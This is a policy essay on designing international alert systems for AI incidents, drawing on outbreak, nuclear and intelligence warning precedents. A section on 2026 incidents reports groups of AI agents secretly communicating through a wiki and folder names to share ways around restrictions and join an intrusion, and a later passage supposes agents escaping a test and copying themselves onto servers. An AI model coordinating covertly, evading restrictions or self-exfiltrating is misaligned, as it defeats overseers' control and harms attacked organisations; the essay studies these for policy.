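B is no worse off in any of these cases, because A can still call B at eleven on Saturday morning, when the assessment ends, and finish the exchange by one in the afternoon. D hears 39 hours after B if the steps follow one another, 13 hours after with automatic release, and one hour after with the short notice.

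The step-by-step total is also the least predictable. If approval took three days instead of one, D would wait 99 hours, but the other two figures wouldn't change. Automatic release caps the delay between governments even if the people responsible for approving the warning are travelling or can't agree.

The limit can shorten the time the allies have to respond before the warning is released. If A starts consulting them only after its exchange with B, their twelve hours end at one on Sunday morning, two hours after the automatic release goes to the hub at eleven on Saturday night. The allies could still comment on the warning and correct it, but they could not count on stopping it. A could give them the full twelve hours by consulting them and B at the same time.

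A could also skip its assessment, and D would then hear after nine hours. But the hub would pass every worried company's first guess to 193 governments, and contact points that received several false alarms a week would soon stop waking anyone. Four hours of checking seems worthwhile to avoid that, at least for a product fault. For stolen weights or a model outside its developer's control, A might do better to send the notice first and check afterwards.

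### What each message would contain

The faster designs work only if the first message is short enough to send without much argument. Suppose A's assessment finds that anyone can set off the lockouts deliberately by sending the agent a support request with certain wording. Officials have good reason to keep that wording out of general circulation. The short notice, which would reach D at two on Saturday afternoon, could leave it out:

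> AI incident: real event. Notice 1 from A, Saturday 11:00. An AI agent that maintains hospital computer systems is changing passwords and locking staff out of patient records. The product and version are listed below. The trouble began at 01:00 after an update. The cause is not yet certain. Disconnect the agent and do not install the update. A duty engineer is available at the number below. The next notice will be sent by 17:00.

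D's health ministry could act on this notice without knowing about the support requests. A also doesn't promise that the cause is innocent, which it couldn't be sure of after four hours.

The version for automatic release would reach D twelve hours later and could contain more. By eleven on Saturday night, A might know how many of its hospitals had failed, which older version of the agent was safe, and how staff could recover their passwords. It might also warn that attackers could set off the fault and advise hospitals to block outside support requests, still without giving the wording. If A had not prepared an update, the hub would send the facts from the original assessment.

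After 51 hours, D would get the fullest message, which could include the confirmed cause, the allies' test results, a corrected update and a list of the countries affected. This would be the most accurate of the three warnings, and it would show hospitals that had installed the update on Sunday how to repair the damage. D should receive it in any of the designs, as a later report that updates the first one.

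The other layers would get their own versions on Saturday. A's officials would tell B by telephone that the agent was A's own product and that they had no sign of hostile intent. They would also explain how to disconnect the agent, and might add whom to ring if B saw something that didn't fit this account. The allied institutes would receive the faulty update and the exact wording over a secure line, because they would need both to reproduce the fault. All the versions would carry the same incident number, so officials in C who received both the secure file and the public notice would know that both described the same event.

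A government won't always be able to warn others without revealing how an attack works. If hospitals could not disconnect the agent and the only defence was to block requests with that exact wording, the advice would reveal the attack. A would then have to choose between telling every government how the attack worked and leaving some hospitals exposed until the company had a repair. A could still send D a short notice to expect trouble and put extra staff on duty, but this would protect patients less well.

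Even with the short notice, ten of the thirteen hours pass before A tells anyone abroad, and no rule between layers can shorten that delay. If the company called its government after two hours, as it did in the original hospital case, D would hear after nine hours. A's own reporting law would have to require that earlier call.

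## Whether a fast inner channel delays the wider warning

Once A's officials know about the faulty hospital agent, they can ring B within minutes. People disagree about whether that call harms D. Supporters of a fast inner channel think it does D no harm, because the call is short, a colleague can write the notice to the hub in the meantime, and B may know something that improves the notice. Critics expect A's officials to lose their urgency once they have reassured a rival and helped their allies. By then the governments whose anger they feared most are satisfied, and the officials have little to gain from a notice to everyone else, which would embarrass them.

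Extra channels could also cause delay by creating confusion. Villarreal mentions concerns that, as disease alert systems multiply, officials become unsure who has to notify whom.

A's government may take days to learn of a fault (detection delay) and then more days to tell other countries (passing-on delay). Only the passing-on delay bears on this dispute, because A can't use an inner channel until it knows about the fault. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* makes a similar distinction between a state's capacity to detect an outbreak and its willingness to report one abroad. The critics' claim is about willingness. Testing it requires knowing when A's government found out, when its favoured partners heard, and when everyone else did.

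### What outbreak studies have measured

The best data come from public health. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) covers 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019. National authorities learned of an outbreak a median of eight days after the first patient's symptoms began, among the 184 outbreaks with usable dates. Countries then took a median of three days to notify the WHO, among 232 outbreaks, and a quarter of notifications took nine days or more.

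More surprisingly, median notification delay rose from one day in 2017 to four in 2019, while median detection delay fell from 14 days to four. The pattern held after Impouma and colleagues adjusted for factors such as the type of disease and the country's income.

Earlier detection seems a likelier reason for the slower reports to the WHO than the African Union's launch of its own disease agency, the Africa CDC, in January 2017. Officials who hear of an outbreak on day four know less about it than officials who hear on day fourteen, so they have more to check before they report. Critics of inner channels could argue that the Africa CDC gave governments a new partner to talk to just as their reports to the WHO slowed down. But Villarreal found that the agency's statute did not require governments to notify it of anything, and Impouma and colleagues did not test whether the agency contributed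 to the delay.

*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) examined 347 outbreaks worldwide that the WHO had listed in its public bulletin. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 20 days to discovery, 32 days to the first public report and 49 days to the WHO's bulletin. Discovery became significantly faster after the revised health regulations took effect in June 2007, but public reporting did not. The faster discovery may have had other causes, because the improvement was largest when Kluberg and colleagues split the data at 2005, two years before the new rules took effect.

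Any benefit or harm from an inner channel would arise between discovery and the first public report. In this study, however, a public report could be a government announcement or an item on a disease-monitoring website, and the data do not include private warnings between governments or outbreaks that a government successfully hid.

Other studies mainly show how long detection can take. *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010* found a median of 29 days from onset to detection in the 16 outbreaks with the necessary dates. Reporting can also be slow in rich countries. During Germany's 2011 *E. coli* outbreak, the median time from a patient's symptoms to the report of the case was at first 20 days, according to *Timeliness of Surveillance during Outbreak of Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infection*. It fell to eight days once officials sped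 up the flow of reports.

A newer study, *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026), examined 83 African outbreaks from 2024. It found that health facilities notified officials in their own country with a median delay of less than a day. This figure does not cover warnings to other countries.

*Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* predicted that local and regional offices would cause more delay than national officials reporting to the WHO. The African data from 2017 to 2019 support this overall, though by 2019 the two delays were about equal.

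### The same alert in two systems

A direct test would compare when a government's close partners and the wider system received the same alert. One German case nearly allows this comparison. On the night of 9 March 2016, a laboratory confirmed that a patient who had worked at a hospital in Togo had Lassa fever, a dangerous viral disease. According to *Control measures following a case of imported Lassa fever from Togo*, the laboratory told Germany's public health institute, the WHO's headquarters, the hospital in Togo and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that night. The next day, the German institute officially reported the case to the WHO's European office, the American and Togolese contact points, and the EU's disease agency through the EU alert system.

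WHO headquarters therefore heard informally before the EU heard officially, and the official reports to both systems went out on the same day. Togo, which was neither in the EU network nor an obvious ally of Germany, got its warning as early as the others. The alert was also useful. A surgeon who had treated the patient in Togo already had a fever when he flew to the United States on 12 March, and he tested positive the next day.

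This is mild evidence for the supporters. But the infection came from abroad, so Germany had little to be embarrassed about, and a gap of a few hours between the official messages would not show up in the dates. The WHO also did not publish its bulletin on the German cases until 23 March.

Regional figures are a weaker comparison. In 2018, states in the Americas met the 24-hour deadline for answering the WHO's questions about possible outbreaks in 39% of cases, and states in the WHO's European region did so in 67%, according to the WHO's office for the Americas (PAHO, 2020). A second PAHO (2020) report gives 43% for the Americas and 88% for the European region in 2019.

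EU members, which make up about half of the European region, have a fast inner channel backed by a legal duty. Villarreal describes the arrangements in North America and the Caribbean as political commitments. Europe is clearly the faster region, whereas we would expect it to be slower if inner channels made officials feel less urgency. Money and staffing probably explain much of the difference, though, and answering a question is easier than volunteering bad news.

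Villarreal points out that the EU and African systems have no equivalent of the WHO's verification step, so the wider warning can arrive later even if a government sends both alerts at the same moment. A consistent gap between inner and outer warnings would therefore not prove that officials had lost interest in the wider one.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 outbreak, there were delays both before and after the international alert. The Chinese government's account, summarised in *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength*, begins on 27 December 2019, when a hospital reported several unexplained pneumonia cases to a district disease control centre in Wuhan. The city's health commission published a notice about 27 cases on 31 December.

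The WHO's office in China found that notice on the commission's website the same day, according to Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021). WHO staff who monitor outbreak news also saw a media report about the cluster on ProMED, an international alert service. The WHO learned of the outbreak online, at least four days after the hospital's report. China shared the virus's genome on 12 January. On 21 January, three weeks after finding the notice, the WHO said there was evidence that the virus was passing between people.

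These dates come from China's own white paper and a longer chronology by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of the pandemic. The panel's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) examined 13 defining moments and stressed how uncertain decisions are when a disease is new. A version for *The Lancet* compared governments' actions with their duties under the health regulations, and examined local, national and international steps, to find where the alert could have been quicker. According to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*, the panel described "two worlds operating at very different speeds", with information moving fast online while the formal alert procedure lagged behind. The panel wanted governments to overhaul the rules.

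Local reporting took days, and the formal system took weeks to settle what the outbreak meant. These delays were not caused by a favoured group of countries hearing first and leaving the others waiting. Even with an excellent hotline to one rival, Chinese officials would still have had to decide what to say on it.

### The first hours of Fukushima

The nuclear accident at Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011 has a record in minutes. The IAEA (2011) gave its board a timeline three months later, and Buglova, in *IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre*, added details from her position as head of that centre. The main steps, in coordinated universal time (nine hours behind Japan), were these:

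| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:46 | An earthquake strikes off Japan's east coast |
| 06:42 | The plant's operator reports a total loss of power to Japanese officials; the IAEA's duty manager hears of the earthquake |
| 07:21 | The IAEA telephones Japan's nuclear regulator |
| 08:06 | The IAEA posts its first information for all member states on a secure website |
| 08:45 | A formal Japanese message arrives and mentions only Onagawa, another plant |
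| 09:45 | A second message names Fukushima Daiichi |
| 19:38 | The IAEA faxes a one-page status report to every contact point |

All member states had access to some information within two hours and twenty minutes of the earthquake, whereas Moscow took 68 hours to disclose the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA's own seismic centre had warned that four plants might be damaged, so the IAEA acted without waiting for Japan to call. At 09:39 it asked for forecasts of how radiation from Fukushima Daiichi might spread, six minutes before Japan sent a message naming the plant.

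There were still two substantial delays in passing on the alert. The operator reported to Japanese officials three hours before the message that named Fukushima Daiichi. Almost ten more hours passed before the IAEA's status report reached every contact point by fax. Governments could check the website in the meantime, but officials had to know there was something to check. The IAEA emailed all its listed addresses at 17:03 and asked recipients to confirm they had read a new message. Two days later it was still reminding contact points that the information was online.

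Governments that asked questions also had to wait for replies. Buglova records that a first answer came by telephone at 09:33, but the first email replies went out between 12:50 and 16:47.

The public learned of the accident in stages. At 11:45, the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) reported a "heightened state of alert" at the plant. At 19:30, it first mentioned a nuclear emergency and the loss of the backup generators.

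Overload at the centre seems to explain the later delay better than any loss of urgency in Tokyo. The centre was collecting facts, answering governments and writing for the public all at once, while the earthquake disaster also occupied the Japanese officials it depended on. However, these timelines cover the IAEA's work, so they leave out any direct calls between Japan and its allies. Critics would need the times of those calls to show that an inner channel had delayed the wider warning.

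This is another reason for an AI hub to copy the food alert system's phone calls outside office hours. A notice posted on a website at two in the afternoon is of little use to D if D's duty officer doesn't log in until ten.

### Developers' deadlines and the agents of 2026

With AI, most of the delay may come before any government knows of the emergency. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the main reporting deadlines for developers. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code's other deadlines resemble those in Article 73 of the AI Act, from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure up to 15 days. The code is voluntary. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, but those that don't sign must show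 this another way.

California's SB 53 requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and within 15 days for other critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours.

The EU code then calls for updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. That schedule suits a regulator investigating an accident, but it is too slow to help a duty officer stop one.

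The incidents of 2026 moved much faster. Simon, a researcher at Microsoft Security, describes two of them in *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026). Both involved groups of OpenAI agents that had no authorised way to communicate with each other.

In the first case, which began in May, agents that were only supposed to read the web found an old feature that let them write to a German programming wiki. People had edited the site only about twenty times in the previous decade. The agents made around 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names, sharing answers to their tasks and ways around their restrictions.

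The second happened during a test of hacking ability and seems to be the Hugging Face breach discussed earlier. One agent decided that its task was impossible, then noticed that it could leave messages in the names of folders in a shared software store. Within a few hours, more than fifty agents had joined and exchanged over a thousand messages. About 1,200 agents eventually joined, and some 700 of them took part in a several-day intrusion into another organisation. Simon worked from published investigations, and the investigators warned that their automated analysis might overstate how well the agents coordinated.

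Even so, a five-day deadline is too long for a network that forms in an afternoon. A developer that noticed the intrusion on its first day could wait until the agents had finished and still report on time. California's deadline never started because the breach fell below the state's threshold. The wiki case is worse for an alert system because it may have caused too little harm to be reportable under most laws.

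With deadlines this long, a faster hotline would make even less difference than in the earlier delay calculation. Suppose the hospital agent's developer takes the full five days to report, A's officials again need four hours to assess the report, and reaching B takes another two. B would hear after 126 hours, or after 124 with an instant hotline. If the developer had to report within 24 hours, B would hear within 30 hours, even with the slower hotline.

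Some companies could move faster than the law requires. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it had a round-the-clock duty roster, emergency contacts in government agencies and a tested ability to restore an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours. The institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents from any of the five large American developers in the same review. The review's evidence ended in late 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Restoring the earlier version of the hospital agent would protect D's patients without any alert, provided D's hospitals used the developer's own servers.

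The critics' worry about passing-on delay still matters, and it matters more when developers report faster. Suppose the fault starts in one hospital and the number affected doubles every six hours. If the company reports after six hours and A takes another four to assess the report, about three hospitals have the fault. If D then waits another day for its warning, the number is about fifty. But if the company takes five days to report, the fault has had time to double twenty times, which would be more than a million hospitals. In practice it would have run out of new hospitals by then, so another day would make no difference to D. A country that tightens its domestic deadline therefore has more reason to check whether its officials tell outsiders promptly.

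### A measurement that would settle it

No study has measured whether warning a few governments first delays the warning to the rest. The Lassa case and the European response times make a large, general delay look unlikely, but they don't rule out some delay, especially when the government with the news is also at fault.

Better records would help show whether a fast inner channel delays the wider warning. Health officials already use a target called 7-1-7, which *Implementation of early warning, alert and response* applied to a Marburg virus outbreak in Tanzania in 2023. It allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days for the early response. An AI version would use hours instead of days, and would also need to include the time between warning the first foreign government and warning the last.

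The 24-hour limit in the health regulations runs from the moment officials assess an event, and Villarreal notes that this moment would be hard to prove. A log for AI incidents could instead start with the company's call to its government, which both sides can date to the minute. It would then record when A first contacted B, each ally and the hub, and when each contact point confirmed that it had read the notice.

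Logs from real incidents could still be misleading. Officials will probably use the inner channel for the gravest emergencies, which are also the ones where they hurry to tell everyone. The inner channel would then look harmless, or even helpful, because the urgency of those emergencies would offset any delay it caused.

Drills can get around this problem. Before each drill, organisers could choose at random whether A's staff had an inner channel, then compare how long the notice to the hub took with and without it. Suppose these times had a standard deviation of four hours. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference requires about 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² drills of each kind. Detecting a six-hour delay would take about eight drills with the channel and eight without, which a group of allies could manage in a year. Detecting a two-hour delay would take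 about 64 of each. The exercises that the G7's finance ministers have planned would be a good place to start.

Staff in a drill don't risk hurting a product or embarrassing a minister, so the experiment would detect delays caused by distraction and confusion better than delays caused by reluctance to warn others. Measuring that reluctance would require governments to let outsiders see the logs of real emergencies, including those the governments handled badly.

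## Whether states will let an alert leave the inner group

A rule of onward notification achieves little if the state that supplied an alert can always stop it from being passed on. But if states can never refuse, they may stop sharing alerts. Suppose A knows that anything it tells C will reach 193 governments within hours. It might still tell C about a faulty hospital agent, but not about a model that can break into banks. C would then miss a warning it would have received under a looser rule.

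Supporters of a strict rule reply that D needs only a few facts, and that A can remove everything secret before the alert leaves the inner group. Sceptics doubt that A can so easily separate the useful facts from the secret ones.

A warning about encryption gives some support to both. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move to newer encryption faster, but the agencies did not reveal which methods were weak. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was valid but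 declined to identify the algorithms. Questions about why the details were secret were "for NSA" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

An ally was therefore told in confidence, while everyone else got advice without an explanation. Anthropic had published research on a different kind of encryption two days before the American warning, and readers could not tell whether the two were connected. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, describes the resulting confusion. Whitehouse distinguished the two on 3 December. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic und OpenAI bestätigen Krypto-Funde*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in identical statements on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics.

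One more sentence in the original warning, explaining that it did not concern Anthropic's paper, would have prevented much of the confusion at almost no risk. Naming the weak algorithms would have been riskier, because it would have shown skilled mathematicians, and anyone with a strong AI model, where to look.

### The third-party rule and the tearline

Intelligence agencies also call originator control the "third-party rule". *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a study of oversight in Europe, describes it as the dominant principle of international cooperation between agencies. The rule requires the supplying agency's consent before its information is shared with a third party, and that agency also decides who counts as a third party. Whitehouse was following this rule when he referred journalists to the NSA.

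The rule is mainly meant to protect sources. If A warns that a gang will use a stolen model on Tuesday, the gang may work out that A has been reading its messages. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that fear of exposing sources deters states from revealing what they know about others' violations of nuclear rules. They found that states shared more intelligence with the IAEA after the agency became better at protecting it.

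An AI hub that could keep secrets might attract more reports for the same reason. The comparison is imperfect because those states were informing on others, whereas A would be reporting a failure at one of its own companies. Carnegie and Carson also find that secrecy gives the states supplying intelligence some leverage and conflicts with the openness expected of international organisations, so D would have reason to worry about a hub that kept secrets very well.

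American agencies partly avoid the problem by writing a second version of a report, called a tearline, which gives the substance without the sources and methods so that more people can read it. *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires tearlines for most threat reports that carry an originator-control marking. The analyst writes the tearline along with the secret version, before anyone has to negotiate its release.

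If no suitable tearline exists, another agency can request one and propose the wording. The originating agency generally has seven days to answer, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. It can refuse, but it must give a reason, and the other agency can appeal. The last appeal is to the Director of National Intelligence.

If A's secret report about the hospital lockout had a tearline, C could immediately send D the product's name and the advice to disconnect it. C would still need A's consent to pass on the rest.

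The system works less well between governments. American agencies may leave foreign information out of a tearline if the country that supplied it has imposed restrictions, so A's notice might lack the one clue that came from C. Nobody has the director's authority to settle an appeal between A and C, so the two would have to agree beforehand on what happens if consent is not given.

American agencies have two ways to share classified information without asking the originator each time. According to FindLaw, a legal reference site, they once needed the originator's approval before passing it on. They may now pass it to another agency with suitable clearance unless the originator has marked the document to require approval. Guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also lets agencies share originator-controlled intelligence with recipients approved in advance.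 Governments could similarly give advance approval for recipients to forward a product's name, its version and the protective step.

### The duty to warn

American intelligence agencies also have a duty to warn people whose lives are in danger, including foreigners. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, formalized this duty in a directive in July 2015. According to FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015), the duty applies when an agency has credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The agency must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them, and may do so anonymously.

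An agency can waive the duty if a warning would unduly endanger its staff, sources or operations, or if the target is a terrorist or already knows of the threat. In 2015, no specific statute backed the directive. A later law, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3374*, adds requirements for imminent threats to US persons inside the United States, so it offers little help to D.

The directive covers only intentional harm. The hospital lockout would fall outside it, however many patients were in danger, because nobody meant to hurt them. A gang's plan to use a stolen model to shut down a hospital would probably qualify.

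American warnings before two attacks in early 2024 showed that such alerts can reach hostile governments. The United States privately warned Iran, with which it had no diplomatic relations, that the Islamic State's Afghan branch was preparing an attack, according to The Independent's *US warned Iran that ISIS-K was preparing attack*. On 3 January, two bombings in Kerman killed at least 95 people. American officials said the warning was specific about the location and early enough to have helped. RFE/RL's *Iran Denies Report Of U.S. Tip-Off Ahead of Deadly Islamic State Attack* reports that the warning came more than a week before the bombings, but that an anonymous source quoted by Iran's state news agency denied there had been a warning.

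In March, American officials privately warned Russia that Crocus City Hall, a concert venue outside Moscow, was a potential target, according to a Washington Post report in the Sun Journal. A day later, the US embassy publicly advised Americans to avoid large gatherings in Moscow, including concerts, for 48 hours. The public warning worked much like a tearline, since it described what to avoid without naming the venue.

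Russian officials seem to have taken the warning seriously at first. They announced that they had stopped an attack on a Moscow synagogue, and one American official said the warning had also covered that attack. A teenager who worked in the concert hall's coat check recalled that managers told staff what to do in an attack and that security checks became stricter. But no attack came at Crocus during the 48 hours. On 19 March, President Putin called the Western warnings "outright blackmail", and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people in the hall.

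The head of Russia's foreign intelligence service complained that the American warning had been too general. The New York Times' *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack* reports that the warning named the right venue but was imprecise about timing. Some American officials speculated that the Russians relaxed after the first few days because they thought the information was wrong. The sender of an AI notice should therefore promise an update, at a stated time, on whether the danger has passed.

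Distrust doesn't always make warnings useless. Putin thanked Washington for information that helped prevent attacks in St Petersburg in 2017 and 2019. Americans have also failed to act on Russian warnings. VOA's *US Invoked 'Duty to Warn' Ahead of Moscow Attacks* (2024) recounts that Russia warned them in 2011 about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who bombed the Boston Marathon two years later.

After the Moscow attack, the United States Mission to the OSCE promised to alert governments "regardless of our relationship" with them (*On the Terrorist Attack at the Crocus City Hall in Moscow*, 2024). That is encouraging, but nobody outside the agencies can count the warnings they decided not to send. Washington also had little to be embarrassed about in either case, because the danger came from a common enemy. A government whose own company has lost control of a model would find it much harder to warn others.

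### Warning everyone while a weakness is open

In June 2017, researchers told processor makers about flaws, later named Spectre and Meltdown, that could let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a computer's memory. Cloud services were especially exposed because customers share the same machines. The companies kept the flaws secret while they prepared fixes, and planned to disclose the flaws on 9 January 2018.

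Art Manion worked at the CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies manage such disclosures. He explained the case for secrecy to the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018). Telling the public about a weakness without providing a defence gives attackers an advantage, so the usual practice is to first tell the companies that can repair it.

The companies Intel warned early about flaws in its chips included Microsoft, Amazon, the Chinese computer maker Lenovo and the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba, according to Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*. The US government was, unusually, excluded. The Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news, and a White House official said the NSA did not know about them either.

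A former NSA employee thought it a "near certainty" that Beijing knew about Meltdown and Spectre before publication, because Chinese authorities monitor such communications. Alibaba called the idea that it had shared the information "speculative and baseless", and researchers saw no evidence of misuse. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018) reports that IBM was the only company to tell senators in writing that it had contacted the US government before publication, though the chip designer Arm testified that it had also contacted the government by then.

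The repairs revealed the flaw before it was announced. Programmers posted changes to Linux, an open-source operating system, but hid the comments that explained them. An engineer at AMD, one of the chipmakers, then wrote to a public mailing list that AMD's processors didn't allow a certain kind of "speculative" memory access. On 2 January, The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) identified the likely problem from clues like these. The companies announced the flaw the next day, six days earlier than planned.

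Smaller cloud companies were unprepared. Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of one, complained that others had had "a six-month head start". The government's cyber response team first pointed users to advice that only a new processor would fully remove the flaws, then recommended software updates instead.

The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018) reports that Intel told reporters it had planned to inform the government but the news broke too soon. ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public* reports instead that Intel saw no need to because hackers had not exploited the flaws. These explanations are hard to reconcile, and governments should not rely on companies to decide when an official needs to know.

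Manion judged the disclosure reasonably successful but thought the companies had worried too much about leaks. The CERT Coordination Center usually tells more people and accepts that the secret may not last as long. Suppose each organisation that knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in any month, independently of the others. Ten organisations have about a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of keeping it for six months. With 193 organisations, the chance falls to 55% after about nine days.

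The real risk of leaks may be lower. Over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations the center had privately notified. He also doubted that one global coordinator could handle nearly every case, and suggested a more formal network of national coordinators. His doubt is a reason not to ask an AI hub to manage repairs, though only forwarding short notices would be much easier.

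A notice to every state in June 2017 would have done little good, because nobody yet had a fix to install. By December, Microsoft was testing its changes with volunteers, and officials everywhere could have acted on a private notice that an urgent update was due on 9 January and would need staff to install it. A Microsoft programme warns approved governments five days before disclosure, but the leak came six days before the planned date.

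Hospitals in the lockout can disconnect the agent immediately, so A has no comparable reason to wait. The delay makes sense only when the recipients can do nothing useful, or when the protective step would reveal the weakness.

### The cost to the state that reports

South Africa reported a new coronavirus variant to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and its scientists announced it the next day. That evening, Britain said it would suspend flights from six southern African countries. On 26 November, the WHO named the variant Omicron, EU members agreed to restrict travel from the region, and the United States announced restrictions on eight countries. South Africa's foreign ministry protested that the bans punished the country for its skill at detecting variants.

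The bans also came too late to keep Omicron out. Dutch officials later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported it. The United States lifted its restrictions at the end of December, when Omicron was already spreading widely among Americans.

Other countries had also banned flights from South Africa after it announced an earlier variant in December 2020, but South Africa still reported Omicron promptly. This is some evidence that the prospect of flight bans doesn't always deter an honest government. But South African scientists publish openly, and laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had posted the new variant's genome too, so the government could not have kept it secret for long. A government with more control over its scientists, or over an AI company's records, might not report.

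For AI, the penalty for sharing an alert would probably be lost sales. Other countries would have good reason to disconnect the faulty version of A's agent, but some might ban everything its company makes. States could agree to limit emergency restrictions to the affected version and lift them once tests show that the repair works. The International Health Regulations give states some protection through confidentiality rules, and they also require governments to justify measures that significantly disrupt travel. That requirement did not prevent the Omicron travel bans, so a similar rule for AI might shorten bans without preventing them.

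D could suffer too if it reported first, because others might assume it was at fault even if its notice described only the harm.

### What could go to everyone at once

For most incidents, A could divide an alert like this:

| Content | When every state should get it |
|---|---|
| That an incident is happening | At once |
| The product and version affected | At once, unless the name would show attackers where to look |
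| What to do | At once, unless the advice would reveal the weakness |
| How the fault or attack works | Once most users can protect themselves |
| Details of the model and its safeguards | After the developer and testing institutes have checked them, and perhaps never in full |
| Who was responsible | Once the evidence is good, except that A should identify its own system at once |

This division protects secrets better than it protects reputations, because naming the product usually identifies the company and its country.

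A stolen model is a difficult test. Suppose someone copies the weights of a model from A that is very good at hacking. D has nothing to disconnect, so A could only advise D's banks and hospitals to install updates, check their backups and prepare for more skilful attacks. The model's name would add little to that advice and might help criminals who wanted to buy a copy, so A could leave it out for a few days.

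Even a notice that left out the company's name would tell the thief that the theft had been discovered. If police were about to seize the only server holding the copy, delaying the notice by a day might protect D better than sending it immediately. There would be much less reason to wait once anyone had used the model in an attack. Meanwhile, other developers would need to know how the thief got in, because their own systems might have the same weakness.

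A might also suspect B's intelligence service. A would then probably share the evidence with its allies and not discuss it with B, since the proposed bilateral channel is not meant for accusations. But a notice of the theft that named no suspect could go to B along with everyone else.

Losing control of a system calls for a different division. Suppose agents from a company in A escape a test and copy themselves onto rented servers in a dozen countries. D needs to find the copies on its own servers, so the protective advice has to include the accounts the copies use and the files they leave behind. In an ordinary attack, A might hold back such details while it investigates.

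The agents might read a public notice and change their behaviour. This is a realistic worry because OpenAI's agents used a public wiki in 2026 to exchange ways around their restrictions. A should therefore keep its public statement short and send the identifying details to every contact point over a secure line.

A should also admit immediately that the agents are its own, so that B doesn't mistake the copies for an attack, though ministers may find this the hardest fact to disclose. Details of how the agents escaped should stay with developers and testing institutes for longer, because someone could use them to release other agents deliberately.

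## Which states would still go uninformed

Even with all three layers in place, D could miss out on a warning about the faulty hospital agent in five ways:

- D wants to join the alert system, but the members won't admit it.
- D has left the system or refused to join.
- The warning reaches D too late to protect its patients.
- The warning arrives in time but doesn't tell D enough to act on.
- No office in D can receive the warning, or the office that receives it can't act on it.

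Rules that join the layers mainly help with late warnings. They do less about the other four problems, and a warning protects D only if it gets past all five. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning has a 90% chance of getting past each problem, given that it has got past the earlier ones. D's chance of being protected is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If D has only a 50% chance of having an office that can act, its chance of being protected falls to about 33%, and a hub that was never late would raise that only to 36%. Raising the chance of having such an office to 90% would restore the 59%. A faster hub therefore does little for a country with no office that can act on the warning.

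### Taiwan and the World Health Organization

Taiwan has its own government and health service, but it is not a member of the WHO because China claims it as Chinese territory. It attended the WHO's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, and the WHO has not invited it since.

According to Taiwan CDC's *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO to possible danger* (2020), Taiwanese officials learned from online sources of at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia in Wuhan at the start of the COVID-19 outbreak. On 31 December 2019, they emailed the WHO's contact point for the health regulations and also wrote to China's disease control centre. The email mentioned that patients had been isolated for treatment, and Taiwan argues that any public health professional could have inferred from this that the disease might be spreading between people. The WHO replied briefly that it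 had forwarded the information to expert colleagues, and China sent a press release. Taiwan News reports that Taiwan's office in Geneva also asked the WHO whether the illness was infectious.

WHO officials describe Taiwan's email as a request for information, not a warning. They also say that it didn't mention transmission between people and that Taiwan was neither the first nor the only one to write, according to Science Times' *A Look Into the 'Ignored' Email from Taiwan to WHO* (2020).

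Taiwan and the WHO disagree less about the facts than about how to describe them. Taiwan says it could not state that the disease was spreading between people because it had no cases of its own. The WHO found the Wuhan notice online the day Taiwan emailed, so it probably learned little from the email. The stronger complaint is that Taiwan asked a sensible question and got no useful answer. The health regulations required China to answer the WHO's requests for information about the outbreak within 24 hours, but not Taiwan's.

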